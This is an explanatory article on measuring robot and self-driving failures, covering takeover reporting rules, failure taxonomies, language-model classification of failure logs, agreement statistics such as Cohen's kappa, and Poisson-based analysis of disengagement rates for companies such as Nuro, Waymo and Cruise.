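| California's monthly reports | System failures, immobilizations, hard braking | Time and place, with cause or minutes stopped | California DMV | Miles travelled | How long a stuck vehicle waited and how it left the lane |

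If a test driver takes over because a sensor has failed and parks without hitting anything, California's DMV would receive a report, but NHTSA would not because there was no crash. In a car with a Regulation 157 recorder, the change of control should be stored, but the authorities would have to know to look for it. They might also learn of it from the manufacturer's reports under Regulation 185, if the monitoring counts such events.

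If the same driver takes over as a precaution, with nothing broken, even California no longer requires a report. The only reliable trace would be in the recorder, and it might be little more than the time the person started driving.

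## How are failures classified, and can software do it?

A recorder may store when a person took over but not why. Somebody then has to read the rest of the log to find the reason, and a company with hundreds of logs needs a way to summarize the reasons found. The usual method is to sort the failures using a failure taxonomy, which is a set of defined classes. Engineers can then see which kinds of failure are common and decide which to fix first.

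The failure rate depends heavily on how failures are classified. In one large set of dives by an underwater robot, either 5% or 43% of dives had a failure, depending on what counts as a failure.

### Four things a class can describe

Suppose an office robot carrying a parcel comes to a closed glass door. Its laser passes through the glass, so its software plans a path straight ahead. The robot touches the door, backs away, tries twice more and stops. Four minutes later a receptionist opens the door, and the robot delivers the parcel late. This failure could be classified by its cause, its visible symptom, its consequence or the recovery it needed.

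| What the class describes | Class for this event | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Obstacle not detected | Laser data, camera images, planned path |
| Visible symptom | Repeated attempts, then a stop | Anyone in the corridor |
| Consequence | Late delivery, no damage or injury | Delivery record |
| Recovery needed | A bystander cleared the way, without a takeover | Video, or a note from the receptionist |

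These descriptions can vary independently. A flat battery would also leave the robot standing in the corridor, so one symptom can have different causes. A heavier, faster robot with the same blind spot might break the glass, a much worse consequence. Recording the descriptions in four separate columns avoids inconsistent labels. If a single list offered "software fault", "stuck", "late delivery" and "human help" as alternatives, all four would be correct for the glass door, and two people could easily choose different ones.

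The symptom is the easiest to record, but it is a poor guide to the cause. *Helping or watching it happen*, a 2026 study of a turn-taking game with a robot, points out that people who use robots often have to infer causes from the robot's behaviour alone. *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction*, a literature review by Honig and Oron-Gilad (2018), cites research suggesting that even trained roboticists often can't tell how a symptom relates to its cause. The receptionist's account therefore belongs in the symptom column, even if she is sure that the robot "crashed".

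A failure's consequences can also need more than one rating. Honig and Oron-Gilad rate how badly a failure affects the robot's work separately from how much it reduces people's willingness to keep using the robot. Bumping into a glass door in front of visitors might score low on the first and fairly high on the second.

Their review also describes a scheme that sorts errors by the recovery they allow. An error is "anticipated" if the robot can backtrack through its plan and reach the goal another way, and "exceptional" if it has to make a new plan. It is "socially recoverable" if the robot can continue with its original plan once somebody helps, and "unrecoverable" if the robot can neither continue nor replan. The glass door was socially recoverable because the receptionist was there. If the robot had known of another corridor, the same blind spot would have caused an anticipated or exceptional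 error. A manager deciding whether robots can work at night, when nobody is around to open doors, would find this column more useful than the one for causes.

The cause is the hardest column to fill in. An engineer could blame the hardware, because the laser can't detect glass; the software, because it kept trying after the first bump; the environment, because most doors aren't transparent; or the person who made the map, because they left the door off it. All four explanations are true, and fixing any one of these problems might have prevented the stop.

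Coders also have to decide how far back to trace a failure. *Human-in-the-loop error detection in an object organization task with a social robot* gives the example of a robot whose list of objects lacks a glue bottle because the detector missed it in an image that the camera had overexposed. One coder might attribute the failure to the detector and another to the camera.

Sometimes a list of failure classes lacks the right one. *Results of the Survey* (2017), a study of failures in robotics, deliberately excluded the environment as an origin of failures because it isn't a defect in any component. Respondents added 13 causes that weren't already on the list, and eight of them concerned complex or changing environments. The exclusion makes sense in a list of bugs, but engineers who used that list to classify the glass door failure would not record that a glass door was involved.

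### Carlson and Murphy's classes

Jennifer Carlson and Robin Murphy, at the University of South Florida, developed one of the best-known robot failure taxonomies in the early 2000s. *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field* (Carlson, 2004) gathered 44 representative failures from 13 studies of ground robots for urban search and rescue and military work. *How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) drew on ten studies and 15 robot models. One study covered the rescue work at the World Trade Center, one followed 13 robots in regular use for two years, and the other eight were field tests at Fort Leonard Wood, a US Army base.

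The taxonomy first asks whether a failure was physical or human:

| Branch | Classes |
|---|---|
| Physical | Effectors (parts that act on the world, such as tracks and arms), sensors, control system, power, communications |
| Human: design | Errors that people introduce while designing, building or modifying the robot |
| Human: interaction | Mistakes (doing the wrong thing) and slips (trying to do the right thing but failing, such as pressing the wrong button) |

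The scheme also classifies physical failures by severity and repairability. A terminal failure ends the mission, while a nonterminal one only makes the robot perform it less well. A failure is repairable in the field if the operators can fix it with the tools they brought. This is probably the most useful distinction for a rescue team, because it determines whether they will have the robot back within the hour. Two-thirds of the failures in two of the studies Carlson used were repairable in the field.

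The thesis presents the classes as sufficient for any failure a ground robot might encounter in the field. Honig and Oron-Gilad disagree, pointing out that the human branch has no class for lapses, such as forgetting to turn the robot off, or for deliberate violations, such as ordering it to drive into a wall. It also doesn't account for uncertainty that comes from the surroundings or from other people and machines.

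Nothing in the robot broke in the glass door case, so "physical" is a poor fit. The closest class is human design failure, because the designers chose sensors that can't detect glass. By that reasoning, nearly any surprise in the environment could count as a design failure, since somebody could have designed for it. Carlson's claim that the classification is complete is therefore defensible, but the design class would include glass doors, bogs and smoke, which need different solutions.

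The robots are two decades old, so their failure rates are now mainly of historical interest. Carlson found a mean time between failures of 6 to 20 hours, depending on the definition of failure. Effectors were the leading cause in one study that Carlson and Murphy examined, at 50% of failures, while the control system was the leading cause in another, at 54%. Pooling those two studies would have suggested two fairly common causes, although each group of robots had one dominant problem.

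In *Follow-up analysis of mobile robot failures*, Carlson, Murphy and Nelson (2004) then applied the taxonomy to three years of data from 15 robots of seven models. The robots averaged 24 hours between failures and were available for use 54% of the time. The control system was the most common source of failures, at 32%. The researchers warned that the times between failures and repair times varied too widely for the averages to predict future failures.

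### Cause, condition and effect in the Sentry study

Sentry is an autonomous underwater vehicle that explores the deep sea, typically for 12 to 24 hours per dive. Its operators at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution write a short account of each dive, including what they expected, what the vehicle did and why the dive ended. *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems* (Thierauf and Scheutz, 2026) uses these accounts to build a taxonomy meant to help a robot respond to its own failures. The data cover dives 300 to 750, about 5,400 hours of operation and more than 12,000 km of travel.

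Each failure gets a cause, one or more conditions and an effect:

| Dimension | Classes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Hardware, software, environment, human | A flooded sensor; a crashed program; contact with the seabed; survey points in the wrong place |
| Condition: frequency | Constant, intermittent | A thruster that keeps stirring up sediment; two sonars that interfere at certain moments |
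| Condition: timing | Before, during or after some state | A motor controller that fails after a power surge |
| Condition: traceability | Correlation, causation | A sensor that stops at depth because of a timer; one that stops because water got in |
| Effect | Abortive, deviative, degradative | The mission ends; the vehicle strays from its path; the battery drains faster, with no visible change in behaviour |

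On dive 510, for example, the operators had attached a methane sensor to the outside of Sentry, and its lopsided drag caused control problems above 0.6 metres per second. Sentry finished its survey levels but wandered from its planned lines, so the effect was clearly deviative. The cause could be hardware or human, depending on whether a coder blames the sensor or the decision to attach it there. The condition, travelling above 0.6 metres per second, is more useful than either cause because it supports a simple speed limit, which the operators adopted for the next surveys.

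This is the main advantage over a scheme that assigns each failure a single cause. Thierauf and Scheutz argue that failures are often connected to several states of the robot and its surroundings, or to other failures, and that a single chain from cause to effect leaves these connections out. For example, poor power regulation can disable several sensors and motors one after another. A coder who had to choose one cause might write "sensor" for a problem that a new sensor wouldn't fix. A planning program could use the conditions directly, by avoiding a power channel that has overloaded the electrical system before. The office robot could learn to take another route when it meets a closed glass door, even before its engineers agree on who was at fault for the first stop.

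However, when Thierauf and Scheutz used language models to classify the dives, they still asked for only one of the four causes per failure. They also acknowledge that timing and traceability are hard to judge from written accounts, because finding a cause usually requires access to the running system. Their data therefore provide the weakest test of the taxonomy's most original part.

The study's results for 445 dives were:

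| Outcome | Dives | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No issues | 253 | 56.9% |
| Deviated from the plan but completed the mission | 168 | 37.8% |
| Aborted during the dive | 24 | 5.4% |

The 5% and 43% mentioned earlier come from this table, which shows 24 failures if only failed missions count and 192 if any departure from the plan does. The wider definition includes changes made because of weather and dives that ran out of time because of scheduling, so 43% doesn't measure how often Sentry broke down. But the narrower definition leaves out 168 dives from which engineers could learn something, including dive 510.

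The paper reports that hardware failures were the most common and that no cause accounted for a majority, but it gives no counts for individual causes, so hardware could have made up 30% of failures or 49%. It also reports that more than one in five faults were constant, and generally associates these with aborted missions. If that share refers to the 192 dives with failures, there were at least 39 constant faults but only 24 aborts, so at least 15 constant faults didn't end a mission.

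### Would two people choose the same class?

A count by class means little if another reader of the same logs would have produced a different one. To check, two people can classify the same events without seeing each other's answers. Suppose two engineers read 100 reports of stopped robots and decide whether the robot or the environment was the main cause:

| | Engineer B: robot | Engineer B: environment |
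|---|---|---|
| **Engineer A: robot** | 40 | 10 |
| **Engineer A: environment** | 20 | 30 |

They agree on 70 of the 100 reports, but would have agreed on some of them even if they had guessed. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each person uses each class. Engineer A chose "robot" for 50% of the reports and engineer B for 60%. By chance, both would choose "robot" 30% of the time (0.5 × 0.6) and both would choose "environment" 20% of the time (0.5 × 0.4), so pₑ is 0.5. Kappa is then (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

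Kappa can be low even when raw agreement is high, if one class is much more common than the other. If both engineers choose "environment" for 82 reports and "robot" for 2, and disagree about the other 16, they agree 84% of the time. But if each chooses "environment" for 90% of the reports, they would agree on 82% by chance, so kappa is only 0.11. The engineers agree that the environment causes most stops, but they rarely agree on which stops it doesn't cause.

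Thierauf and Scheutz had two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, classify the dives. The models fully agreed on 264 of 387 categorizations, or 68%. The study doesn't report kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, so it's unclear how good 68% is. If both models answered "yes" to a yes-or-no question 80% of the time, they would agree that often by chance. But each categorization had several steps, and full agreement presumably required the same answer at every one. With four independent steps, the models would need to agree about 91% of the time on each to reach 68% overall, which would be respectable. The study could have resolved this by reporting agreement separately for each question.

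The researchers resolved the 123 disagreements by hand. Reviewing only the disputed cases is a sensible use of limited time, but it can't catch an error that both models made. Two models can easily misclassify a vague account in the same way, for example by attributing the failure to a sensor because the operator mentioned it first. Checking a random sample of the 264 cases where the models agreed would give an estimate of how often that happened.

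When people disagree, the definitions are often the cause. The two engineers could adopt a rule such as "choose the part that our team would have to change", which would put the glass door failure under software if they planned to fix it with an update. They could also merge the classes they keep confusing. This would raise agreement, but if they made the list to find out whether the robot or the building needs work, they would lose that information.

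### When the class list changes midway

People often discover that a list of failure classes is missing one only after using it for a while. For example, a company whose robots stop 20 times a month might add a class for glass in June because of all the glass doors.

| Month | Environment | Software | Glass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 12 | 8 | not on the list | 20 |
| June | 7 | 6 | 7 | 20 |

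The robots behave as before, but seven stops have moved to the new class, five from "environment" and two from "software". As a result, environmental stops appear to have fallen by 42% and software stops by 25%. An analyst could add the seven stops back if they had all come from one class, but the monthly totals don't show how many came from each of the two.

The safest remedy is to reclassify the old events using the new list, which is possible only if the company kept the logs as well as the labels. Classifying one month's events under both lists takes less work, and comparing the results gives an estimate of how many events changed category. Either way, the company should record which version of the list was used for each label, just as it records the robot's software version for each event.

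The Sentry study made a change of this kind. At first, the models had to label each mission a success or a failure. GPT-4o labelled some dives as failures that Claude labelled as successes, because the vehicle had a problem but still reached its goals. The researchers then had Claude further label these cases as "fully successful" or "contains deviation", and counted "contains deviation" as a failure event.

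This was a good correction, since it separated the outcome of a mission from whether anything went wrong during it. But they appear to have asked the extra question only about dives on which the models disagreed. If both models had called a dive successful despite a small deviation, it would be counted among the 253 without issues. Asking the question about every dive would have avoided this, and would have taken little extra work, since software was doing the reading.

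### How software can derive the classes

Language models can do some of the manual work that led California's DMV to abandon its planned list of causes for hard braking. The Sentry researchers wrote the classes themselves and had models apply them to written accounts. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) describes a method that also produces the classes, using recordings of failures.

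**Choosing the frames.** The software starts at the moment of failure and examines a window of camera images on either side. Many of these are nearly identical, especially if the robot was standing still. An image model called CLIP converts each image into a list of numbers, and the software compares these lists to see how similar two images are. Working backwards from the last frame it kept, i, the software next keeps

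i′ = the latest frame j before i with sim(j, i) < τ

where sim is the similarity of the two frames and τ is a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and the robot fails at frame 60. If frames 59, 58 and 57 have similarities of 0.98, 0.97 and 0.95 to frame 60, the software skips them. If frame 56 has a similarity of 0.82, the software keeps it and compares still earlier frames with that one. It does the same forwards from the failure to capture the aftermath.

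For the glass door, this might leave a few images showing the approach, the bumps and the receptionist. It could also remove nearly all of the four-minute wait, so the length of the stall would have to come from the log's timestamps.

**Explaining each failure.** The selected frames go to a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. The model describes the scene and the robot's behaviour, then infers a plausible cause. In one test, on robot arms, Gupta and colleagues also gave the model the robot's task and the actions the arm had carried out. This helps to distinguish a bad plan from a good plan carried out badly, which can look alike on camera.

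To group the explanations, a language model reads them all and proposes classes, each with a name, a short description and keywords. The number of classes is not fixed in advance. Because small changes in the wording of the request can affect the result, the model first rephrases the request several times and produces a separate set of classes for each version. It then combines these sets into a single taxonomy, merging classes that overlap.

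Finally, the language model assigns each explanation to the classes that fit it best and marks those that fit none as outliers. The outliers may be rare or new kinds of failure, so they are worth reviewing by hand. The share of failures in each class shows how common that class is.

The paper describes the process as unsupervised, meaning that nobody has to label the failures in advance. A person or system still has to identify each failure and mark when it happened, which is easy for a collision but harder when a robot waits behind a glass door without touching it. A takeover log could supply many of these timestamps, since people often intervene at roughly the time something goes wrong.

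### Kitchens, crashes and corridors

Gupta and colleagues tested the method in three domains:

| Domain | Recordings | Some of the classes | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arms doing kitchen tasks | 100 simulated and 30 real failures | Manipulation and control failures; perception and state awareness failures | Eight classes defined by experts |
| Road driving | 1,500 dashcam videos of crashes and near misses | Rear-end collisions; unsafe cut-ins; impaired visibility | A US government list of pre-crash scenarios |
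| Indoor navigation | Collisions of a simulated robot in an office | Thin protruding objects; featureless surfaces; misjudged narrow gaps | Failure types that earlier researchers had found by hand |

The road videos come from cars with human drivers, because the researchers had no public logs of autonomous vehicle failures. The driving classes also mix consequences, such as "rear-end collision", with causes, such as "impaired visibility", and a driver in fog can easily have both. The method allows more than one class per failure, so both can be recorded, but the frequencies could then add up to more than 100%. Asking the model for cause, symptom, consequence and recovery separately would be a simple improvement.

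The kitchen data allow the most detailed check because experts had already explained and classified the failures. Explanations from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the experts' reasons in 76% of the simulated cases and 57% (17 of 30) of the real ones. The drop matters because companies' logs record real failures.

To compare the two sets of classes, Gupta and colleagues had a language model rate the similarity of every pair from 0 to 1. They then calculated two averages:

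- **Cluster precision** takes each discovered class and finds its best match among the experts' classes. The average was 0.920.
- **Taxonomy coverage** takes each of the experts' classes and finds its best match among the discovered ones. The average was 1.000, meaning that every expert class had a full match.

The harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either is low, was 0.958. An older method, which groups texts by topic and uses a language model to describe the groups, reached 0.875. The new method's advantage came from reconciling several attempts, since its single runs averaged 0.849, slightly worse than the older method.

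The software also assigned individual failures to the classes, with an F1 score of 85.5%. A simpler method, which compares the text of each explanation with each class, scored 32.4%. F1 combines the share of assignments that were correct with the share of each class's true members that the software found. The paper gives little detail about how the researchers determined the correct assignments.

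### Does the taxonomy help the robot?

A list of failures can match the experts' list without being useful, so Gupta and colleagues used the office robot's failure classes to decide where to collect more training data. They added demonstrations around features such as blank walls and thin objects, and retrained the robot's policy with 40,000 additional samples. Its failure rate fell from 46% to 18%, compared with 34% when the same number of samples came from all over the environment.

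More data of any kind prevented 12 failures per 100 runs, and choosing where to collect it prevented another 16. This is the paper's most convincing result, because counting collisions in a simulator doesn't require anyone to judge the failure classes.

The paper doesn't give the number of runs behind the percentages. With 50 runs for each policy, a 95% confidence interval for the 16-point gap would stretch from about −1 to 33 points, so chance could explain the gap, though it almost certainly couldn't with several hundred runs. The comparison also doesn't show that the classes were necessary, because collecting data wherever the robot had crashed, without naming or grouping the crashes, might have worked as well. The classes should help most in a new building, where the robot has no history of crashes but there will be blank walls.

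A second experiment supports this to some extent. The researchers gave a vision-language model recent camera images and asked it to warn of danger, with or without the list of known failure classes. The table gives the model's F1 scores.

| Test | Without the classes | With the classes |
|---|---|---|
| Driving, same dataset | 54.1 | 71.4 |
| Driving, different dataset | 69.6 | 77.9 |
| Office robot, same building | 67.4 | 77.2 |
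| Office robot, different building | 40.5 | 50.0 |

The list helped in all four tests. A conventional classifier the researchers trained on labelled collisions scored slightly higher in the original building, at 78.8, but fell to 22.4 in the new one. A score of 50 is still too low to rely on for safety.

In one demonstration, the robot's policy treated a glass door as an opening. The monitor detected a similarity to a known kind of failure and switched to a geometric planner, which avoided the collision. That switch is a takeover by a safety layer, and a log that stored the failure class with it would show an engineer why the monitor intervened.

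### When a language model grades the result

The same model, OpenAI's o4-mini, created the classes, assigned failures to them and graded how well the classes matched the experts', so its grading may miss its own earlier mistakes. For example, if o4-mini wrongly treats "picked up the wrong cup" and "didn't see the cup" as the same problem, it could merge them in its taxonomy and then give the merged class a perfect score. Gupta and colleagues used fixed instructions and settings that make the grades repeatable, but not necessarily correct.

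The combined score, which the paper describes as penalizing vague classes, does so only if the grader gives them low marks. Suppose the taxonomy had a single class, "robot did the task badly", and the grader rated it 0.8 similar to each of the experts' eight classes. Precision, coverage and their mean would all be 0.8, even though an engineer would learn nothing from the taxonomy.

Two comparisons offer some support for using o4-mini as the grader. When Gupta and colleagues compared several models' explanations of the simulated kitchen failures, o4-mini gave Gemini's explanations 76% and its own 46%, so it wasn't simply favouring its own writing. On the real failures, a grading setup from earlier research gave Gemini 55%, close to the 57% o4-mini gave it. These similar averages are mildly reassuring, though they don't prove that the two graders agreed about individual failures.

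Cosine similarity compares numerical representations of two texts, much as the first stage compares images, and doesn't use a grader. On the real kitchen failures, it ranked Gemini last of the five models, while o4-mini's grades ranked Gemini first. The cosine ranking isn't definitive, because texts about the same pot and sink can score as similar even if they give different causes for the failure.

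 The grader is probably closer to the truth here, but only a human check could confirm that.

Two people could do such a check in a day or two by comparing Gemini's 130 kitchen explanations with the experts' reasons, without seeing o4-mini's grades. Kappa between the two people would show how clear the task is, and kappa between each person and o4-mini would show whether the grader is about as reliable as a person. For the taxonomy, they would rate only 80 pairs, matching each of the ten discovered classes with each of the eight expert classes. The reviewers should also use unpublished failures, because the kitchen dataset dates from 2023 and its classes may have been in the models' training data.

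Even a perfect grader would only establish that the software agrees with the experts, who could all be wrong about the cause. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that vision-language models can produce plausible but incorrect explanations, and that no single taxonomy is the correct one. They suggest testing the explanations in simulation. For the office robot, an engineer could replace the glass door with a wooden one and replay the approach. If the robot still drove into the door, the glass was not the cause.

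## What does a takeover rate say about reliability?

After sorting a year's takeovers by cause, engineers usually want to know whether takeovers were less frequent than the year before. The vehicles may have driven further in one year than in the other, so engineers divide the number of takeovers by the exposure, such as the distance driven. The resulting rate depends on how reliable the machine is, but also on the roads, the person in the driver's seat and luck. Of the last three, luck is the easiest to estimate.

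### Rates, averages and availability

The event rate λ is the number of events N divided by the exposure x:

λ = N / x

If N is the number of takeovers and x is the distance in miles, the inverse, x / N, is the mean distance between takeovers. If N is the number of failures and x is operating hours, it is the mean time between failures (MTBF). A robot that fails ten times in 200 operating hours has a rate of 0.05 failures per hour and an MTBF of 20 hours.

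A takeover rate can vary a good deal depending on which hours count as exposure. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019) report in *Robotic Reliability Engineering* that TritonBot, a robot receptionist and tour guide at the University of California San Diego, worked for 108.7 hours in February 2018. It spent 22.1 of those hours talking to people or showing them round, and the rest waiting. If staff had rescued it ten times that month, it would have needed help once per 10.9 hours of work, or once per 2.2 hours of interaction. The second figure is the better guide to how it would do in a busier building, assuming it gets into trouble with visitors and not while standing in the hallway.

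Neither the rate nor the MTBF includes the time a robot spends out of action. Availability does:

availability = MTBF / (MTBF + mean time to recovery)

The table compares two robots that both fail after every 20 hours of operation, on average, and are needed around the clock.

| | Recovers in 2 minutes | Recovers in 2 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | 99.8% | 90.9% |
| Time out of action per week | 17 minutes | 15.3 hours |
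| Failures per week | 8.4 | 7.6 |

The slower robot has fewer failures per week only because it spends more of the week broken. Dividing failures by operating hours instead of calendar time removes this advantage.

Fast recovery can make frequent failures almost harmless. TritonBot's voice recognition program used to crash every few hours and restart by itself. The robot kept working, and its developers only noticed the restarts later in the logs, which led them to a memory leak. By contrast, the robots in Carlson, Murphy and Nelson's study ran for 24 hours between failures but were available only 54% of the time. If both figures count hours the same way, each failure kept a robot out of service for about 20 hours.

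### The Poisson model

An MTBF of 20 hours doesn't mean that a robot will usually run for 20 hours. The simplest way to calculate what it will do is the Poisson model, which gives the probability of k events during an exposure x:

P(k) = e^(−λx) (λx)^k / k!

The probability of no events is e^(−λx). A robot with an MTBF of 20 hours has a 67% chance of finishing an eight-hour shift without a failure, but only a 37% chance of lasting 20 hours.

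The formula assumes that the rate stays constant, that one event doesn't change the chance of another, and that events happen one at a time. Real takeovers often break these assumptions. A software update can change the rate overnight, and a loose sensor can cause six takeovers in an afternoon. Without a merging rule, each tap on the controls counts as a separate takeover, which also produces clusters.

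If the assumptions hold, the variance of the count equals its mean. A fleet that expects 100 takeovers a year will then record between about 80 and 120 in most years by luck alone. Clustered takeovers vary more than this. Statisticians measure the excess with the dispersion, φ:

φ = Σ (y − μ)² / μ, divided by the degrees of freedom

In this formula, y is the observed count in each period and μ is the model's expected count. Suppose a fleet drives the same distance each month and records 4, 5, 3 and 12 takeovers. The mean is 6, the sum is 8.3, and dividing by three degrees of freedom gives a dispersion of 2.8. A true Poisson process would give about 1. To allow for the excess, an analyst multiplies the standard error by the square root of the dispersion, which is about 1.7 here.

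Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, estimated the dispersion of four companies' disengagements in California. It was close to 1 for Cruise and Zoox, but 2.03 for Waymo and 2.99 for Pony.ai. An ordinary Poisson calculation assumes a dispersion of 1, so it would have made the Waymo and Pony.ai results look considerably more certain than they were.

### Nuro's takeovers tripled per mile

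Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, had many more disengagements per mile in the last year of California's old reports than in the year before. The totals below come from Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* (2026).

| Reporting year | Miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | Per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 210,544 | 103 | 2,044 | 0.49 |
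| 2025 | 157,561 | 244 | 646 | 1.55 |

An advocacy group compiled these figures from the DMV's data while campaigning against a ballot measure from Uber, Nuro's partner. The group's totals and averages are consistent with each other, but the state's own files are a better source for decisions about Nuro.

The rate in 2025 was 3.2 times the rate in 2024. To see whether luck could explain this, take the logarithm of the ratio and calculate its standard error from the two counts:

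standard error = √(1/103 + 1/244) = 0.118

The 95% interval is the logarithm of the ratio plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which converts back to a ratio between about 2.5 and 4.0. If Nuro's takeovers were as clustered as Pony.ai's, with a dispersion of about 3, the interval would widen to between 2.1 and 4.7. It would include 1, meaning no change, only if the dispersion reached about 25, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

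It is much harder to say what did change. Nuro's mileage fell by a quarter, so it might have stopped driving some easy roads, but losing those miles would explain only part of the rise in its takeover rate. Even if the missing 53,000 miles had been free of takeovers, losing them would have raised the rate by only a third, and the number of takeovers more than doubled.

The new robotaxis that Nuro was preparing with Uber and the carmaker Lucid are unlikely to account for most of the 141 extra takeovers. Bloomberg's *Uber to Take on Waymo in San Francisco With Lucid Robotaxis* (2025) reports that people were still driving those cars manually in late October 2025. The reporting year ended on 30 November, which left a month of autonomous driving at most.

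The remaining possible explanations are worse software, new software that was still immature, harder routes, drivers told to take over sooner, or broader criteria for what to report. The company had begun licensing its technology to others in September 2024, which could have led to almost any of these. The two annual totals fit all of them equally well. Telling them apart would require the takeovers and miles for each route and software version, plus the instructions drivers received.

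If Nuro's takeovers followed the Poisson model at an average of one per 646 miles, about a third of the stretches between them would be longer than 700 miles, and one in 22 would be longer than 2,000. Consumer Watchdog misread this average in its headline that Nuro "could not go 700 miles" without human intervention.

The group also compared Nuro with Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, which averaged 60,682 miles per disengagement. That average is based on only 20 disengagements, so its 95% interval runs from about 39,000 to 99,000 miles. Zoox is far ahead of Nuro even at the lower end, but the interval accounts only for chance. The California DMV wrote in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), when it published the data, that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

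### The driver is part of the measurement

Companies train safety drivers to take over if they feel at all uncomfortable, according to the consultant Brad Templeton in Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019). An earlier Robohub article, *California publishes robocar intervention reports*, points out that drivers and companies differ in what they count as a doubt.

For example, suppose that in every 10,000 miles a car meets two dangerous situations, in which the software would do something unsafe, and 100 odd but harmless ones, in which the car might hesitate beside a skip or pass a hedge a little closer than most people would. A cautious driver takes over in 95% of the dangerous situations and 20% of the odd ones. A relaxed driver takes over in 80% and 2%.

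| Per 10,000 miles | Cautious driver | Relaxed driver |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers in dangerous situations | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Takeovers in harmless situations | 20 | 2 |
| All takeovers | 21.9 | 3.6 |
| Miles per takeover | 457 | 2,778 |
| Dangerous situations with no takeover | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The software is identical in both cases, but it looks six times as reliable with the relaxed driver, who also lets four times as many dangerous situations through. The percentages are invented, but the gap they produce is about twice as large as the change in Nuro's rate. New driver instructions could in principle have caused all of Nuro's rise.

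The driver also affects how well the rate tracks improvements in safety. If an update halves the number of dangerous situations, the car becomes much safer, but the cautious driver's takeovers fall only from 21.9 to about 21, a change that would be too small to distinguish from noise. If an update halves the number of harmless situations instead, the same driver's takeovers fall by 46%, although the car is no safer.

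A company that wants to prevent crashes during testing should still prefer cautious drivers to relaxed ones, and accept that most of their takeovers will be false alarms.

### When the count is zero

If a fleet has not yet had any events of a rare type, dividing zero by the mileage gives a rate of zero, which is hardly ever a sensible estimate. After x miles without an event, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 / x on the rate, with 95% confidence.

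The rule follows from the Poisson model. The chance of seeing no events is e^(−λx), which equals 5% when λx is about 3. At any higher rate, a record with no events would be even less likely. The rule also works approximately for tasks, so a robot that has completed 30 deliveries without help might still need help with about one in ten.

Nuro (2024) announced in September that its research vehicles had driven more than a million autonomous miles with no at-fault incidents. By the rule of three, the true rate of such incidents could still be as high as about one per 333,000 miles. Templeton's rough figure for human drivers is one police-reported accident per 500,000 miles, regardless of fault. Nuro's vehicles could therefore drive somewhat worse than people do and still have this record.

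It may also describe the software and its safety drivers together. At Nuro's 2024 rate in California, a million miles would include about 490 takeovers, any of which might have prevented an incident.

Showing that a fleet causes fewer deaths takes much more driving. Templeton puts the human rate at about one death per 80 million miles, so a fleet would need about 240 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, but the rule doesn't apply to it because people have died in crashes involving its cars. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes fatal crashes in which Waymo did not appear to be at fault. An analyst could exclude those deaths, but would then also have to exclude deaths in crashes where the human driver was not at fault from the human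 rate.

The starting point also has to be fair. Anyone can get a zero by counting from the day after the last incident.

### Following each vehicle through time

An annual average doesn't show changes during the year. Early researchers used fairly simple methods to look for trends. In 2018, Banerjee and colleagues fitted straight lines to data from 2016 and 2017, relating disengagements per mile to the total miles a company had driven. Such a line can show that takeovers become rarer as a company gains experience, but total mileage always rises over time, so the line can't separate the effect of experience from the effects of anything else that changed over the same months.

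Better data arrived in December 2017, when California began publishing the date of each disengagement instead of monthly totals. Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, used two years of these reports to model each vehicle separately. In a recurrent-event model, the same vehicle can have an event again and again, and the rate can change between events. Theirs has the form

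λᵢ(t) = λ₀(t) xᵢ(t)

where xᵢ(t) is the distance vehicle i drives on day t, in thousands of miles, and λ₀(t) is the company's rate per thousand miles on that day. If the company's rate is 0.12 and a car drives 100 miles a day, the model expects 0.012 disengagements a day, or one every 83 days. On days when the car stays in the garage, it expects none. The state's files give mileage by month, so the researchers had to spread each month's miles evenly over its days.

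They tried three standard curves for λ₀(t) from software reliability and a flexible curve built from joined pieces. The flexible curve fitted best for Waymo, Cruise and Pony.ai, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. For Zoox, the best of the standard curves reduced to a constant rate, which is the ordinary Poisson model.

The model can also test whether some cars disengage more often than others, which matters because a single faulty car can distort a fleet's average. It multiplies each vehicle's rate by a factor that averages 1 across the fleet, so a car with a factor of 2 has twice as many disengagements per mile as the average car. Hong and colleagues found no sign of such differences at any of the four companies.

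Pan and colleagues later fitted a simpler model to the same data. It uses one count per company per month and assumes a steady percentage change. The table combines the two studies, with ranges calculated from Pan and colleagues' standard errors.

| Company | Vehicles | Thousand miles | Disengagements | Per thousand miles | Monthly change in rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 123 | 2,710 | 224 | 0.083 | −2% | −5% to +1% |
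| Cruise | 304 | 1,279 | 154 | 0.120 | −7% | −9% to −5% |
| Pony.ai | 23 | 191 | 43 | 0.225 | −14% | −20% to −6% |
| Zoox | 32 | 98 | 58 | 0.593 | +1% | −4% to +5% |

A fall of 7% a month compounds to 58% in a year, so Cruise's improvement was substantial if it was real. Waymo had the lowest rate but no clear trend, and Pan and colleagues conclude that its rate should still be monitored.

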